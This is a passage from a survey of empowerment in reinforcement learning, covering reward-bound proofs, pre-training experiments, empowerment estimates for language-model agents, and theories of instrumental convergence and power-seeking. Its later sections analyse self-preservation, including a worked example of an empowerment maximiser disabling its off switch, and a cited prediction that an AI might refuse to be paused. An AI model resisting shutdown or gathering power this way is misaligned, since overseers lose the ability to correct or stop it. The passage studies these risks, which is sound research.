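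The proof first compares the best skill with one particular skill, z, and with the average over all the skills. The best skill does at least as well as the better of these two. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them, and here the average part has mean zero, so

J(s) ≥ ½ · average of |return of z − average return of all skills|

The gap follows a normal distribution, because expected reward is a weighted sum of the states' rewards. Its standard deviation, d(z), measures how far the occupancy of skill z lies from the average occupancy. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so J(s) ≥ d(z)/√(2π) for every skill z.

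The rest of the proof shows that the mutual information can be large only if these distances are large. Mutual information is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences, each of which is at most ln(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how much two distributions differ, using squared gaps between their probabilities. Since ln(1 + x) is at most about 0.805 times √x, each divergence is at most a multiple of a distance. Averaging the divergences and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the mutual information is at most 0.805 times the root mean square of d(z). Combining the two steps gives the divisor, 0.805 × √(2π) ≈ 2.02.

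The guarantee can be far below the agent's real gain. In the 5-by-5 room with a horizon of eight steps, an agent can choose any of the 25 cells and has 4.64 bits of empowerment. The proof also works for a fixed horizon, where it guarantees an average reward of 1.6, while the true average is 9.8. In small test worlds, Ji and colleagues found that the bound was closest when the agent had strong control over a few outcomes. The bound became looser as they weakened the control or added outcomes.

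When an agent's control is weak, its empowerment shrinks roughly with the square of that control, while its expected gain in reward from choosing shrinks in proportion to it. Suppose an agent can aim at either of two outcomes but gets the intended one only 55 percent of the time. Its empowerment is 0.007 bits, less than a hundredth of that of an agent with perfect control, but its expected gain is a tenth as large.

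The theorem also assumes that the agent immediately knows which skill suits the new reward. An agent that has to try out its skills may take longer to find the right one if it has many.

### Why the guarantee does not rank states

Theorem 4.3 doesn't imply that the state with more empowerment is the better place to wait for a reward. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with two starting states. From the first, the agent can choose between two targets and always reaches the one it picks. From the second, it can aim at any of three targets, and it hits the one it picks with probability 23/30, or about 77 percent, and each of the other two with probability 7/60.

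The two certain targets give one bit of empowerment, and the three uncertain ones give 0.57 bit. To find the expected reward in the uncertain case, write p for the probability of a hit. Aiming at a target with reward r gives

p·r + ½(1 − p)·(sum of the other two rewards)

This equals (3p − 1)/2 times r, plus a term that is the same for every target and has mean zero. At p = 23/30 the factor is 0.65, so on average the agent gets 65 percent of what it would get if it never missed. If the rewards have a variance of one, the best of three averages 0.846, so the agent expects 0.550, slightly less than the 0.564 average for the best of two.

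By this calculation, the two certain targets are slightly better. Ji and colleagues get the opposite result because they set the variance of the rewards equal to the number of targets, which is two in the first case and three in the second. A larger variance makes the rewards differ more, so the agent gains more from choosing between them.

| Starting state | Empowerment (bits) | Expected reward, variance = number of targets | Expected reward, variance = 1 |
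|---|---|---|---|
| Two certain targets | 1.00 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Three targets, hit 23 times in 30 | 0.57 | 0.953 | 0.550 |
| Three targets, hit 8 times in 10 | 0.66 | 1.026 | 0.592 |

Ji and colleagues scale the variance so that the results don't depend on how finely the world is divided into states. If they split every state in two, and each skill's occupancy in the same way, doubling the variance keeps the distribution of returns the same. That is a good reason to scale when redescribing one world, but it doesn't justify giving two starting states in the same world different reward priors. An agent deciding where to wait faces the same uncertainty about rewards whichever state it chooses, so the last column is the relevant one.

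The conclusion also holds with equal variance if the example changes slightly. If the agent hits its target 80 percent of the time and lands on each of the other two 10 percent of the time, the three uncertain targets give a higher expected reward but less empowerment. Three targets give the higher expected reward once the hit rate exceeds 7/9, or about 78 percent, but they give more empowerment only from about 90 percent. Between those rates, an agent that maximises empowerment waits where the expected reward is lower.

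### Control that makes no difference to the reward

In a continuous world, an agent's empowerment can be unlimited even if its choice of skill barely affects its reward. In Proposition G.2, Ji and colleagues construct a world where K skills lead to K different states inside a ball of radius ε, which can be arbitrarily small. As soon as the agent leaves its starting state, its position is enough to identify the skill it is using. The mutual information is therefore g·log₂ K bits, which grows without limit as K increases. But if the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, the expected rewards of any two skills differ by at most 2gε.

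Suppose a robot can move a pointer to any of 1,024 positions within one millimetre. With a discount factor of 0.9, it has 9 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes by at most one unit per metre, choosing the best position instead of the worst gains at most 0.0009 units. A robot that can only choose between two positions a metre apart has 0.9 bits of empowerment, but it can gain up to 0.9 units. The first robot has ten times the empowerment of the second, but its maximum gain is a thousandth as large.

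Noise reduces the problem. If random movements of about a centimetre blur the pointer's final position, the 1,024 settings become nearly indistinguishable and the first robot's empowerment almost disappears. Designers can also add noise to the measurement, as SEE did. But they then have to decide which distances are too small to matter, which depends on what the agent might later have to do. A millimetre matters for putting a key into a lock but not for walking across a room.

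A similar failure can happen with finitely many states if the reward prior doesn't treat them alike. On the platform with eight one-way doors, an agent that must leave at once has 2.70 bits of empowerment at a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the reward in the rooms is uncertain but always the same in all eight, perhaps because it depends on the weather. The agent can choose which room it ends up in, but its choice doesn't affect its reward.

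Proposition H.2 generalises this case. For any number of skills K, Ji and colleagues construct a world in which the mutual information is g·log₂ K bits and the benefit of choosing a skill is exactly zero. The total variance of the rewards can still be as large as one likes. They prove this by counting dimensions. A world with one starting state and K targets has K + 1 states, so a reward function can vary in K + 1 independent directions. The K skills differ from their average in at most K − 1 of these directions, which leaves at least two that the skills don't affect. All the variance of the reward prior can lie in those remaining directions.

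A weaker guarantee still holds for less extreme priors. Proposition H.1 multiplies the bound from Theorem 4.3 by the standard deviation of the reward in the direction where it varies least, measured relative to a prior that treats all directions alike. If that standard deviation is a tenth of what it would be under the even prior, the guaranteed benefit is also a tenth as large. The actual benefit may be much larger if the agent controls what the reward depends on.

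Real tasks rarely come from a prior that treats all states alike. Neighbouring positions usually have similar value, and most differences between states don't matter. For example, the colours of the 128 lamps don't matter to a hungry agent. Turner and colleagues define POWER as an average over a chosen reward prior, so it can take this into account. Ji and colleagues call their results a partial answer to the AI Empowerment Hypothesis. The hypothesis has a provable basis in finite worlds with a neutral reward prior, but it doesn't hold in general.

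### Starting from the middle of the possible behaviours

Empowerment might also give an agent a good behaviour to start learning from, whatever state it is in. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the skills that maximise mutual information don't include an optimal policy for every reward function. However, the average of these skills is the best starting point when an adversary picks the reward function to make the agent do as badly as possible.

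This follows from the ball picture in the section on centrality. The average occupancy of the best skills is the ball's centre, so an agent that starts there minimizes the largest divergence it might have to cover.

The result depends on how the agent adapts. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that it changes its occupancy directly and incurs a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A real learning algorithm changes the parameters of a policy, and a small change in parameters can produce a large change in occupancy, or the reverse. Protection against the worst reward function also doesn't imply good performance on average. Theorem 4.3 covers average performance, but it assumes that the agent only picks one of its existing skills. Yang, Zhou and colleagues later studied the same question theoretically in *Task Adaptation from Skills* and concluded that adapting to a later task depends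 critically on how diverse and separable the skills are.

### Mixing empowerment with a reward

An agent that already has a task can use empowerment as an extra reward while it learns. In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019) expected this to help most at the start of training, when the policy is poor and the agent seldom finds the reward. They weighted the task reward by α and the empowerment term by β. The method is ordinary reinforcement learning when β is zero, and the agent maximises accumulated one-step influence when α is zero. They proved that the combined problem gives each state a unique value and that their algorithm converges to these values.

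The paper's grid-world example shows how empowerment and reward can conflict. The goal is in the lower left, while the states with the highest empowerment are in the upper right. As weight shifts from empowerment to reward, the most valuable states move from the upper right to the lower left.

The weights can determine whether the agent does its task at all. In the 5-by-5 room, one-step empowerment is 2.32 bits at the centre and 1.58 bits in a corner. Suppose a robot gets one unit of reward for each step it spends at a charger in the corner, plus β units per bit of empowerment. A patient robot will go to the charger and stay there if β is below about 1.36. Above that value, it will stay in the centre.

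Leibfried and colleagues then tested two learning algorithms on simulated robots with continuous movements, running each test ten times. The first algorithm trained one policy on both terms. The second learned empowerment separately and added it as a bonus to soft actor-critic, a leading algorithm at the time.

Both approaches improved early learning on three pendulum tasks. On harder tasks, the first algorithm sped up early learning with a four-legged robot, and the bonus helped soft actor-critic with a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. By the end of training, the first algorithm had outperformed two older methods on every task except the hopper, but it wasn't consistently better than soft actor-critic. The bonus didn't always help. Leibfried and colleagues expected mixed results, since a task may reward states with low empowerment. They suggested, but didn't test, changing the balance between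 reward and empowerment during training, which would fit their finding that empowerment helped most at the beginning.

### Pre-training on empowerment

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis more directly in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* by separating the two phases. They first trained an agent in a grid world with empowerment as its only reward, then gave it a goal, replaced the reward and continued training the same policy.

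To avoid choosing a horizon, they used a discounted sum,

E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

with λ = 0.95 and terms up to about the length of an episode, which was 32 steps. With a single horizon of 32 steps, most cells had nearly the same empowerment, as in the 5-by-5 room at eight steps. The sum keeps the differences that appear at shorter horizons.

Agents were trained on every possible goal cell with two simple learning algorithms, REINFORCE and a basic actor-critic. Each algorithm had 835 training runs, five for each of 167 goals. Pre-trained agents learned with less data than agents that started from scratch, and the advantage was larger for REINFORCE than for the actor-critic. Pre-training on five-step empowerment also helped REINFORCE in a version where the agent slipped left or right 20 percent of the time.

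Very short and very long horizons gave less benefit than intermediate ones. The discounted sum did well, and its results hardly depended on λ.

Pre-training helped two more advanced algorithms less. It made no clear difference to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and it helped a deep Q-network (DQN) learn faster and reach a somewhat better final result. Schneider and colleagues suggest that pre-training steadies noisy learning, which the advanced algorithms already do by other means. But the tasks also differed. PPO and DQN saw images that showed the goal, which changed between episodes, while the simpler algorithms received only the agent's position and had one fixed goal. The difference in results may therefore come from the task as well as the algorithm.

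Schneider and colleagues also compared two ways of using empowerment. One policy sought out cells with high empowerment. The other imitated the action distribution that achieves the maximum in the definition of empowerment. In an open cell, where five actions lead to five different cells, the one-step maximum is reached when all five actions are equally likely, so this policy moves almost at random. Both beat training from scratch, but the policy that sought empowered cells learned fastest.

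That ranking doesn't follow from Eysenbach and colleagues' result about starting points, although Schneider and colleagues use that result to explain why pre-training should work. The geometry favours starting from the average behaviour of the best skills, and a policy that walks to one empowered cell and stays there can have a very different occupancy. The policy may have an advantage because it has already learned to walk to a central place close to most goals.

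The test conditions were also favourable. The world was finite, the researchers could compute its empowerment exactly, and every cell was the goal equally often, much as in the reward prior of Theorem 4.3. The simpler agents pre-trained for 16 million steps, as many as they then had for learning a goal. That much pre-training makes sense only if one pre-trained policy serves many goals. Schneider and colleagues compared empowerment with training from scratch, not with other kinds of pre-training, such as practice at reaching random cells. Their results show that pre-training on empowerment can help with unknown goals in a small world, but not that it prepares an agent better than the alternatives.

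### Does empowerment predict how well language models perform?

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used empowerment to measure how capable an agent is without designing tasks for it. Their agents are language models that act by writing text, for example to click a link or call a software tool. Their measure, a form of effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the agent's present action and its state at a random later time, averaged over the states it visits.

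Empowerment is hard to calculate from text because many sentences can describe the same state. The EELMA algorithm turns each observation into a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It then learns to predict later observations with and without knowing the agent's action, and estimates empowerment from how much knowing the action improves the predictions. In grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where empowerment can be calculated directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put everything in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.

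In these games, agents with higher empowerment tended to earn more reward. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. Giving the agent a memory of its last few steps raised both empowerment and performance.

The researchers then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of realistic tasks on simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of site, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with discounted reward. The shopping site showed no clear relation, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. With all 16 combinations of model and site pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, though this was still higher than the −0.04 to 0.16 for simpler measures, such as the variety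 of pages visited.

Discounting strongly affects these results because it favours agents that finish quickly. On the forum site, o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, but o3 took more steps and had 0.39 bit of empowerment compared with GPT-4o's 0.71. GPT-4o mini completed only five tasks but still had more empowerment than o3, at 0.42 bit.

Song and colleagues also tested three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model on a second benchmark, in which agents handle customer-service requests. For airline requests, larger models had more empowerment and earned more reward. For retail requests, where all three models failed at least 93 percent of the tasks, smaller models had more empowerment. They invented many invalid commands and received many different error messages, which counted as influence over the software.

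Song and colleagues derive a lower bound on average reward from effective empowerment, but it holds only if rewards are spread evenly over the states and the agent favours actions with higher expected reward. An agent that keeps inventing commands doesn't meet the second condition. The bound therefore gives the least assurance about weak agents, whose competence is most in doubt.

EELMA also counts correlations that aren't causal, which the original definition of empowerment excludes. The researchers collected their data by giving the agents many different goals, and EELMA doesn't take into account which goal an agent had. Suppose an agent always scrolls down before it looks for printers and up before it looks for cameras. The scrolling predicts which product page it will reach but has no effect on it. An agent that succeeds at many different goals will also tend to score highly, because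 its early actions predict where it will end up, so some correlation between EELMA's score and performance is built into the design.

The measure may be more useful for finding important moments within a task. Song and colleagues changed one site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do anything else. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bit on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure gives an idea of how large the estimation error is. Logging in earned no reward, but it gave the agent access to every later task on the site.

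These correlations compare different agents, while the AI Empowerment Hypothesis is about what happens when an agent seeks empowerment. A better model may both influence its surroundings more and complete more tasks, without either causing the other. To test the hypothesis with language models, researchers would have to start the same model in states with different potential empowerment, or train it to seek states with high potential empowerment before giving it a goal.

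## Is maximising empowerment a form of power-seeking?

An agent that maximises empowerment seeks a kind of power by design, because it maximises its own influence over what happens next. Most of the debate about power-seeking AI concerns agents with some other goal. According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Stephen Omohundro argued for a version of this in 2008, and Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual formulation in 2012.

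Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, divides all the strategies open to an agent into two groups. If the best strategies for most simply describable goals fall into one group, the article calls that group a convergent instrumental strategy. For example, an agent that makes paperclips and one that keeps a button pressed would both do better by staying switched on, although neither goal includes staying on.

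An agent that seeks options as a means to a goal gives them up when that achieves the goal, as someone saving for a house spends the money when the right house comes up. An agent that seeks options for their own sake keeps them, as a miser keeps money. On the platform with eight one-way doors, an agent with a goal in the third room goes through the third door, but an empowerment maximiser stays where it is.

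### Power as average success

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measures it by how well an agent could do on average over a reward prior:

POWER(s) = (1 − g)/g × average over R of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here V(s, R) is the highest discounted return the agent can get from state s under the reward function R, and g is the discount factor. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent can't control it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step, so the value doesn't grow without limit as g approaches one.

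Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At a dead end the agent gets the same reward at every step, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can move freely between two states and stay in either, it settles in the one with the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so the agent's POWER is 2/3.

Turner and colleagues also consider a pair of states where the agent can stay in the first but must return to it after each step in the second. If the second state has the higher reward, the agent can visit it only every other step. The agent's POWER in the first state is (2/3 + g/2)/(1 + g), where g is the discount factor, or about 0.59 when g is 0.9.

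| Starting point | POWER (g = 0.9) | Empowerment at any fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Two states, can stay only in the first | 0.59 | 1 bit |
| Two states, can stay in either | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| Eight states, can stay in any | 0.89 | 3 bits |

Empowerment is the same in the second and third rows because the agent only has to be in the right state at one moment. POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay there.

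When an agent can reach k states in one step and stay in any of them, its POWER under these rewards is k/(k + 1) and its empowerment is log₂ k, so the two measures rank such situations in the same order. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER can't exceed the average reward of the best state in the world. If the agent can reach every state in one step with certainty and stay in any of them, POWER reaches that limit and empowerment is also at its maximum.

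Elsewhere the measures can differ because POWER depends on the reward prior. If only the dead end ever gives a reward, the dead end has the most POWER, although its empowerment is still zero.

Patience also affects POWER. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − g. In the 5-by-5 room, the centre is four moves from a corner, so at a discount factor of 0.99 their POWER differs by at most 0.04. Their two-step empowerment differs by 1.1 bits however patient the agent is. For a patient agent, large differences in POWER arise only from moves that are slow, uncertain or impossible to reverse, such as falling through a trapdoor.

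Like empowerment, POWER assumes that the agent knows what all its actions do. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy leads a person to buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They therefore also define a version based on the policies the agent would actually find, which means an agent can gain power by learning. In their example, an agent can finish in any of five states, but two of them require one particular action out of an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, its power is 0.50 if it acts at random, 0.75 if it can find three states and 0.83 if it can find all five.

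### Why most reward functions favour staying alive

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument with a simplified game of Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive and finish with a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, two make dying best and four make surviving best.

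The 2021 theorems generalise this count. An agent's options in a state are the discounted occupancies it can produce from there. Suppose that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option in state B into an option also available in state A. Then, among all the priors made by reassigning a given prior's rewards to different states, at least as many give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A.

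A similar result applies to actions. If one action leads to a region containing a copy of the region that another action leads to, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second. The result assumes that the agent can't enter either region any other way.

These symmetries are hard to satisfy exactly, so Turner and colleagues prove a further result about agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. The proof compares only the cycles of states where these agents can end up, ignoring what happens along the way. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state. Shutdown is usually a state the agent can't leave, so for most reward functions these agents avoid it.

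Seeking POWER is not always optimal. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe a world where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Suppose a very patient agent faces three rooms in a row. It can enter the first or second room, stay in any room, and move only forwards. From the first room it can settle in any of the three, so its POWER there is 3/4. From the second it can settle in two, so its POWER there is 2/3. But if the second or third room is the best, which happens two times in three, going through the first room wastes a step. At a long horizon, an empowerment maximiser would enter the first room, where its empowerment is 1.58 bits, and stay there, which is the best behaviour for only one reward function in three.

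### From reward functions to real agents

The 2021 theorems assume finite worlds, full information and optimal behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli showed that optimality isn't necessary. They call a decision-making procedure retargetable if, whenever it chooses from a smaller set of outcomes, swapping some of the values it takes as input makes it choose from a larger set. If n different swaps do this without overlapping, at least n times as many inputs lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

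A procedure that always takes the same action isn't retargetable. Neither is a learning algorithm that is too weak to respond to its reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the DQN algorithm never learned to leave the first room, so rewarding it for objects in other rooms couldn't change its behaviour. Algorithms that explore better can respond to such rewards, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

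They also acknowledge, citing a separate 2022 argument by Turner, that a trained network doesn't necessarily optimise the reward used to train it. Reward changes the network during training, but the network may behave differently in new situations. This weakens the inference from claims about "most reward functions" to claims about "most trained agents". The same applies to empowerment, since an agent trained with an empowerment reward may not seek empowerment in a world unlike the one it trained in.

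In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this supports predictions of catastrophe. Money would help most people with their goals, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. To predict that AI agents will disempower humanity, one has to show that they would pursue power however much it harmed people. Thorstad argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't establish this.

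He also objects to counting states. He imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other in one step and do things such as count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so the danger is easy to fix. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do, which also undermines the argument about shutdown.

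An empowerment maximiser can't give the second reply, because it has no preferences among states and its objective depends only on whether it can tell them apart. In a Dreamland of 1,024 distinguishable states, it would have ten bits of empowerment at every step, so it would enter unless it could have more empowerment elsewhere.

Thorstad's third objection is that we can learn little about any actual agent by permuting its rewards. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have had values that favoured robbing her, but their upbringing made this unlikely, and listing more crimes they could have favoured doesn't make it more likely. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They noted that some permutations are more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards, but that avoiding the bad ones may still be hard. The theorems don't show how often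 training produces harmful goals, which is an empirical question.

### What would an agent with random goals choose?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random. If the agent has only two acts to choose from, neither is more likely to be chosen. With three or more, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, because an act with one certain outcome is more likely to be very good or very bad than an act whose value is averaged over many possible outcomes. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration, the probabilities of choosing three acts are about 38, 33 and 29 percent.

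Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and a bias towards acts that leave more choices later. He denies that the second is a bias towards survival, resources or power, although it may favour the same act as one of those in particular decisions. Two of his biases resemble the two terms of empowerment, which increases with the variety of outcomes an agent can choose from and decreases with the part of that variety left to chance. These are slight tendencies in Gallow's agent, but an empowerment maximiser always follows them.

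Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more favourable conclusion about survival. He treats an agent as more powerful in one situation than in another if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). If one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival meets this condition if a living agent could get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing.

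The disagreement depends on how finely one describes outcomes. Gallow mostly considers decisions in which every outcome includes the act that led to it. Dying and surviving idly are then different outcomes, and an agent could prefer either. A living agent can therefore no longer reach every outcome that dying would lead to. Tarsney's assumption seems reasonable for an agent that cares about the outside world, such as the number of paperclips in it, but less so for one that cares about its own existence or conduct.

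Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Empowerment at a given horizon gives a complete ranking, so the result applies to it. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6.

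| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bit | 0.21 bit |
| Expected reward if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Expected reward if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Average expected reward if values are uniform and independent | 0.60 | 0.60 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers the first situation, and one that is hard to please prefers the second. With uniform rewards, the two are equally good on average, but the first has twice the empowerment. An agent that always chose the first would have a preference that doesn't come from instrumental reasoning alone.

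These disagreements matter less as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Empowerment is also at its maximum when an agent has absolute power. Tarsney shows that no situation is better than absolute power for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goal. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about AI agents with a real chance of near-total control than about agents in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

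### An agent built to seek options

An agent that is switched off has zero empowerment, because nothing it could do affects what follows. Empowerment is never negative, so no state scores lower. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment therefore never prefers being off to being on, whereas a goal-directed agent might accept or even prefer shutdown if that served its goal.

An agent that maximises empowerment may also give up some empowerment in the short term to avoid being shut down. Suppose it starts at the centre of the 5-by-5 room, with a two-step horizon and a discount factor of 0.9. Someone will switch it off after ten steps unless it first reaches a corner, which disables the switch. Staying at the centre forever would give it a discounted total of 37 bits, and it would lose at least 12.9 of them by being off from the tenth step. Walking to the corner and back takes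 eight steps and loses at most 7.8 bits, so the agent disables the switch even though it has no task to finish.

A greedy agent with the same horizon would let itself be switched off. The shutdown doesn't affect the scores it compares until only three steps are left, which is too few to reach the corner four moves away. A short horizon can therefore keep a maximiser from resisting shutdown, but only if the agent doesn't also add up its future empowerment.

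The maximiser also has a reason to gain options, even at some risk. Each doubling of the number of states it can reliably reach adds one bit of empowerment. Suppose an agent that could keep E bits forever gets one chance to double its options, with some probability of being destroyed in the attempt. It gains on average if that probability is below 1/(E + 1), a threshold that falls as E grows but never reaches zero. An agent with one bit would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, and one with ten bits would accept up to 9 percent.

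Other features make an empowerment maximiser less like the agents that worry AI safety researchers. It has no use for influence that its sensors don't register. An agent that senses only its position gains nothing from money unless the money helps it get somewhere within its horizon. But in the Crafter game, where the sensed outcome was the inventory, the agent accumulated tools and materials. The maximiser also has no further goal to use its power for, so it may settle in one place and do nothing. How dangerous it is therefore depends on what its designers let it sense, how far ahead it looks, and whether the most empowered state it can find is harmless.

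*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) directly connects empowerment with power-seeking. Hayashi and Takahashi study AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns by predicting its own actions. In their version of Self-AIXI, the objective includes a term for the gap between the agent's policy and the optimal one. They show that an approximate form of empowerment equals a mutual information minus this gap. The gap shrinks to zero as the agent learns, and they conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment and seeks power even when doing so doesn't immediately increase its reward.

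The conclusion is stronger than the derivation supports. Closing the gap makes the approximation more accurate but doesn't increase the mutual information, so it gives the agent no reason to move to states where it has more influence. The paper also makes a simpler point that doesn't depend on the derivation. If two regions offer the same reward but one offers more control, an agent that seeks only reward may be indifferent between them, while one that also seeks empowerment prefers the region with more control. Hayashi and Takahashi report no experiments.

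### Preserving options instead of gaining them

Some researchers have tried to keep an agent from closing off options without encouraging it to gain more. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under a baseline such as doing nothing. The agent incurs a penalty if it locks a room but gets no bonus for opening one that was already locked, even though opening it would increase the agent's empowerment.

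Attainable utility preservation, which Turner presents in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, rewards an agent for its main task and penalises it for any gain or loss in its ability to complete a range of other tasks. If the change is measured against doing nothing, and doing nothing leads to shutdown, then disabling the off switch is a large gain and incurs a large penalty. An empowerment maximiser would instead have an incentive to disable the switch.

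The method is meant for cases where designers have specified the wrong reward and want to correct it later. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment while following the wrong instructions, correcting the instructions won't restore the equipment. Turner hopes that an agent that stays able to do many other tasks will also stay able to do the right one. In small grid worlds, randomly generated tasks were enough to make the agent behave cautiously, and the method later worked in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

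### When other agents share the world

Whether one agent gains empowerment at another's expense depends on how the other behaves. Suppose two people each have a switch that toggles the same lamp. If the second person never presses theirs, the first has one bit of empowerment over the lamp, but if the second presses half the time at random, the first has none. In that case, an empowerment maximiser at the first switch could gain one bit by taping over the second switch, which would leave the other person with no control. It would have this incentive even if it felt no hostility and didn't care whether the lamp was lit.

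But power doesn't have to be scarce. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all of whom would go along with whatever anyone suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the toppings, and by the same reasoning each has as much empowerment as the menu allows. He expects power to be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to one another.

In 2007, Capdepuy and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents that greedily maximised their own empowerment. The agents kept disturbing one another's surroundings, but each sensed only how many others were nearby, so the simulation couldn't show whether an agent would single out a rival and take away its options.

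Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius built game opponents that minimise the player's empowerment (*New and Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, 2018). According to Turner and colleagues, this produced adversarial behaviour. This result shows that losing empowerment can be bad for a player, but it doesn't show that an agent maximising its own empowerment would cause such a loss. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER has that effect.

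An agent could also seek power on other people's behalf. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) predicts that an AI designed to increase human power would protect its own existence and might sometimes refuse to be paused. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether a power-seeking robot is a problem if people's empowerment rises along with its own.

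## What happens when an assistant maximises a person's empowerment?

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants can still try to protect and widen that person's options. The usual alternative, inferring the person's goal from their behaviour and then helping with it, can fail if the person acts inconsistently or has a goal the assistant never considered. Maximising the person's empowerment requires only a model of what the person's actions can change, not a guess about their goals. That model includes the assistant's own behaviour, because the assistant can block or open a door the person needs to use.

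Salge and Polani proposed something like this in 2017, in *Empowerment as Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to protect themselves, so a robot has to understand what words such as "harm" mean. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that Salge and Polani's substitute needs no language. It combines the person's empowerment, the robot's own empowerment, and the person's influence over the robot.

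### Clearing a path without knowing the destination

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the idea into a learning method. They describe a person trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. Their assistant learns to do the second, because its reward is

R(s) + c × (the person's empowerment)

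Here R covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets how much the person's empowerment counts.

In Du and colleagues' first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in a grid world. The assistant could move the blocks, and it could see the person but not the goal. They compared this empowerment-maximising assistant with assistants that inferred the goal from a list of candidates, and ran 100 trials with random goals. The table shows the share of trials in which the person reached the goal and the average number of steps in successful trials.

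| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the spread of final states | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

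Goal inference was the better method when the list of possible goals was short and correct. When it failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the true goal. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further clues. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have moved the block. The test suits empowerment, though, because the person's only problem was being trapped.

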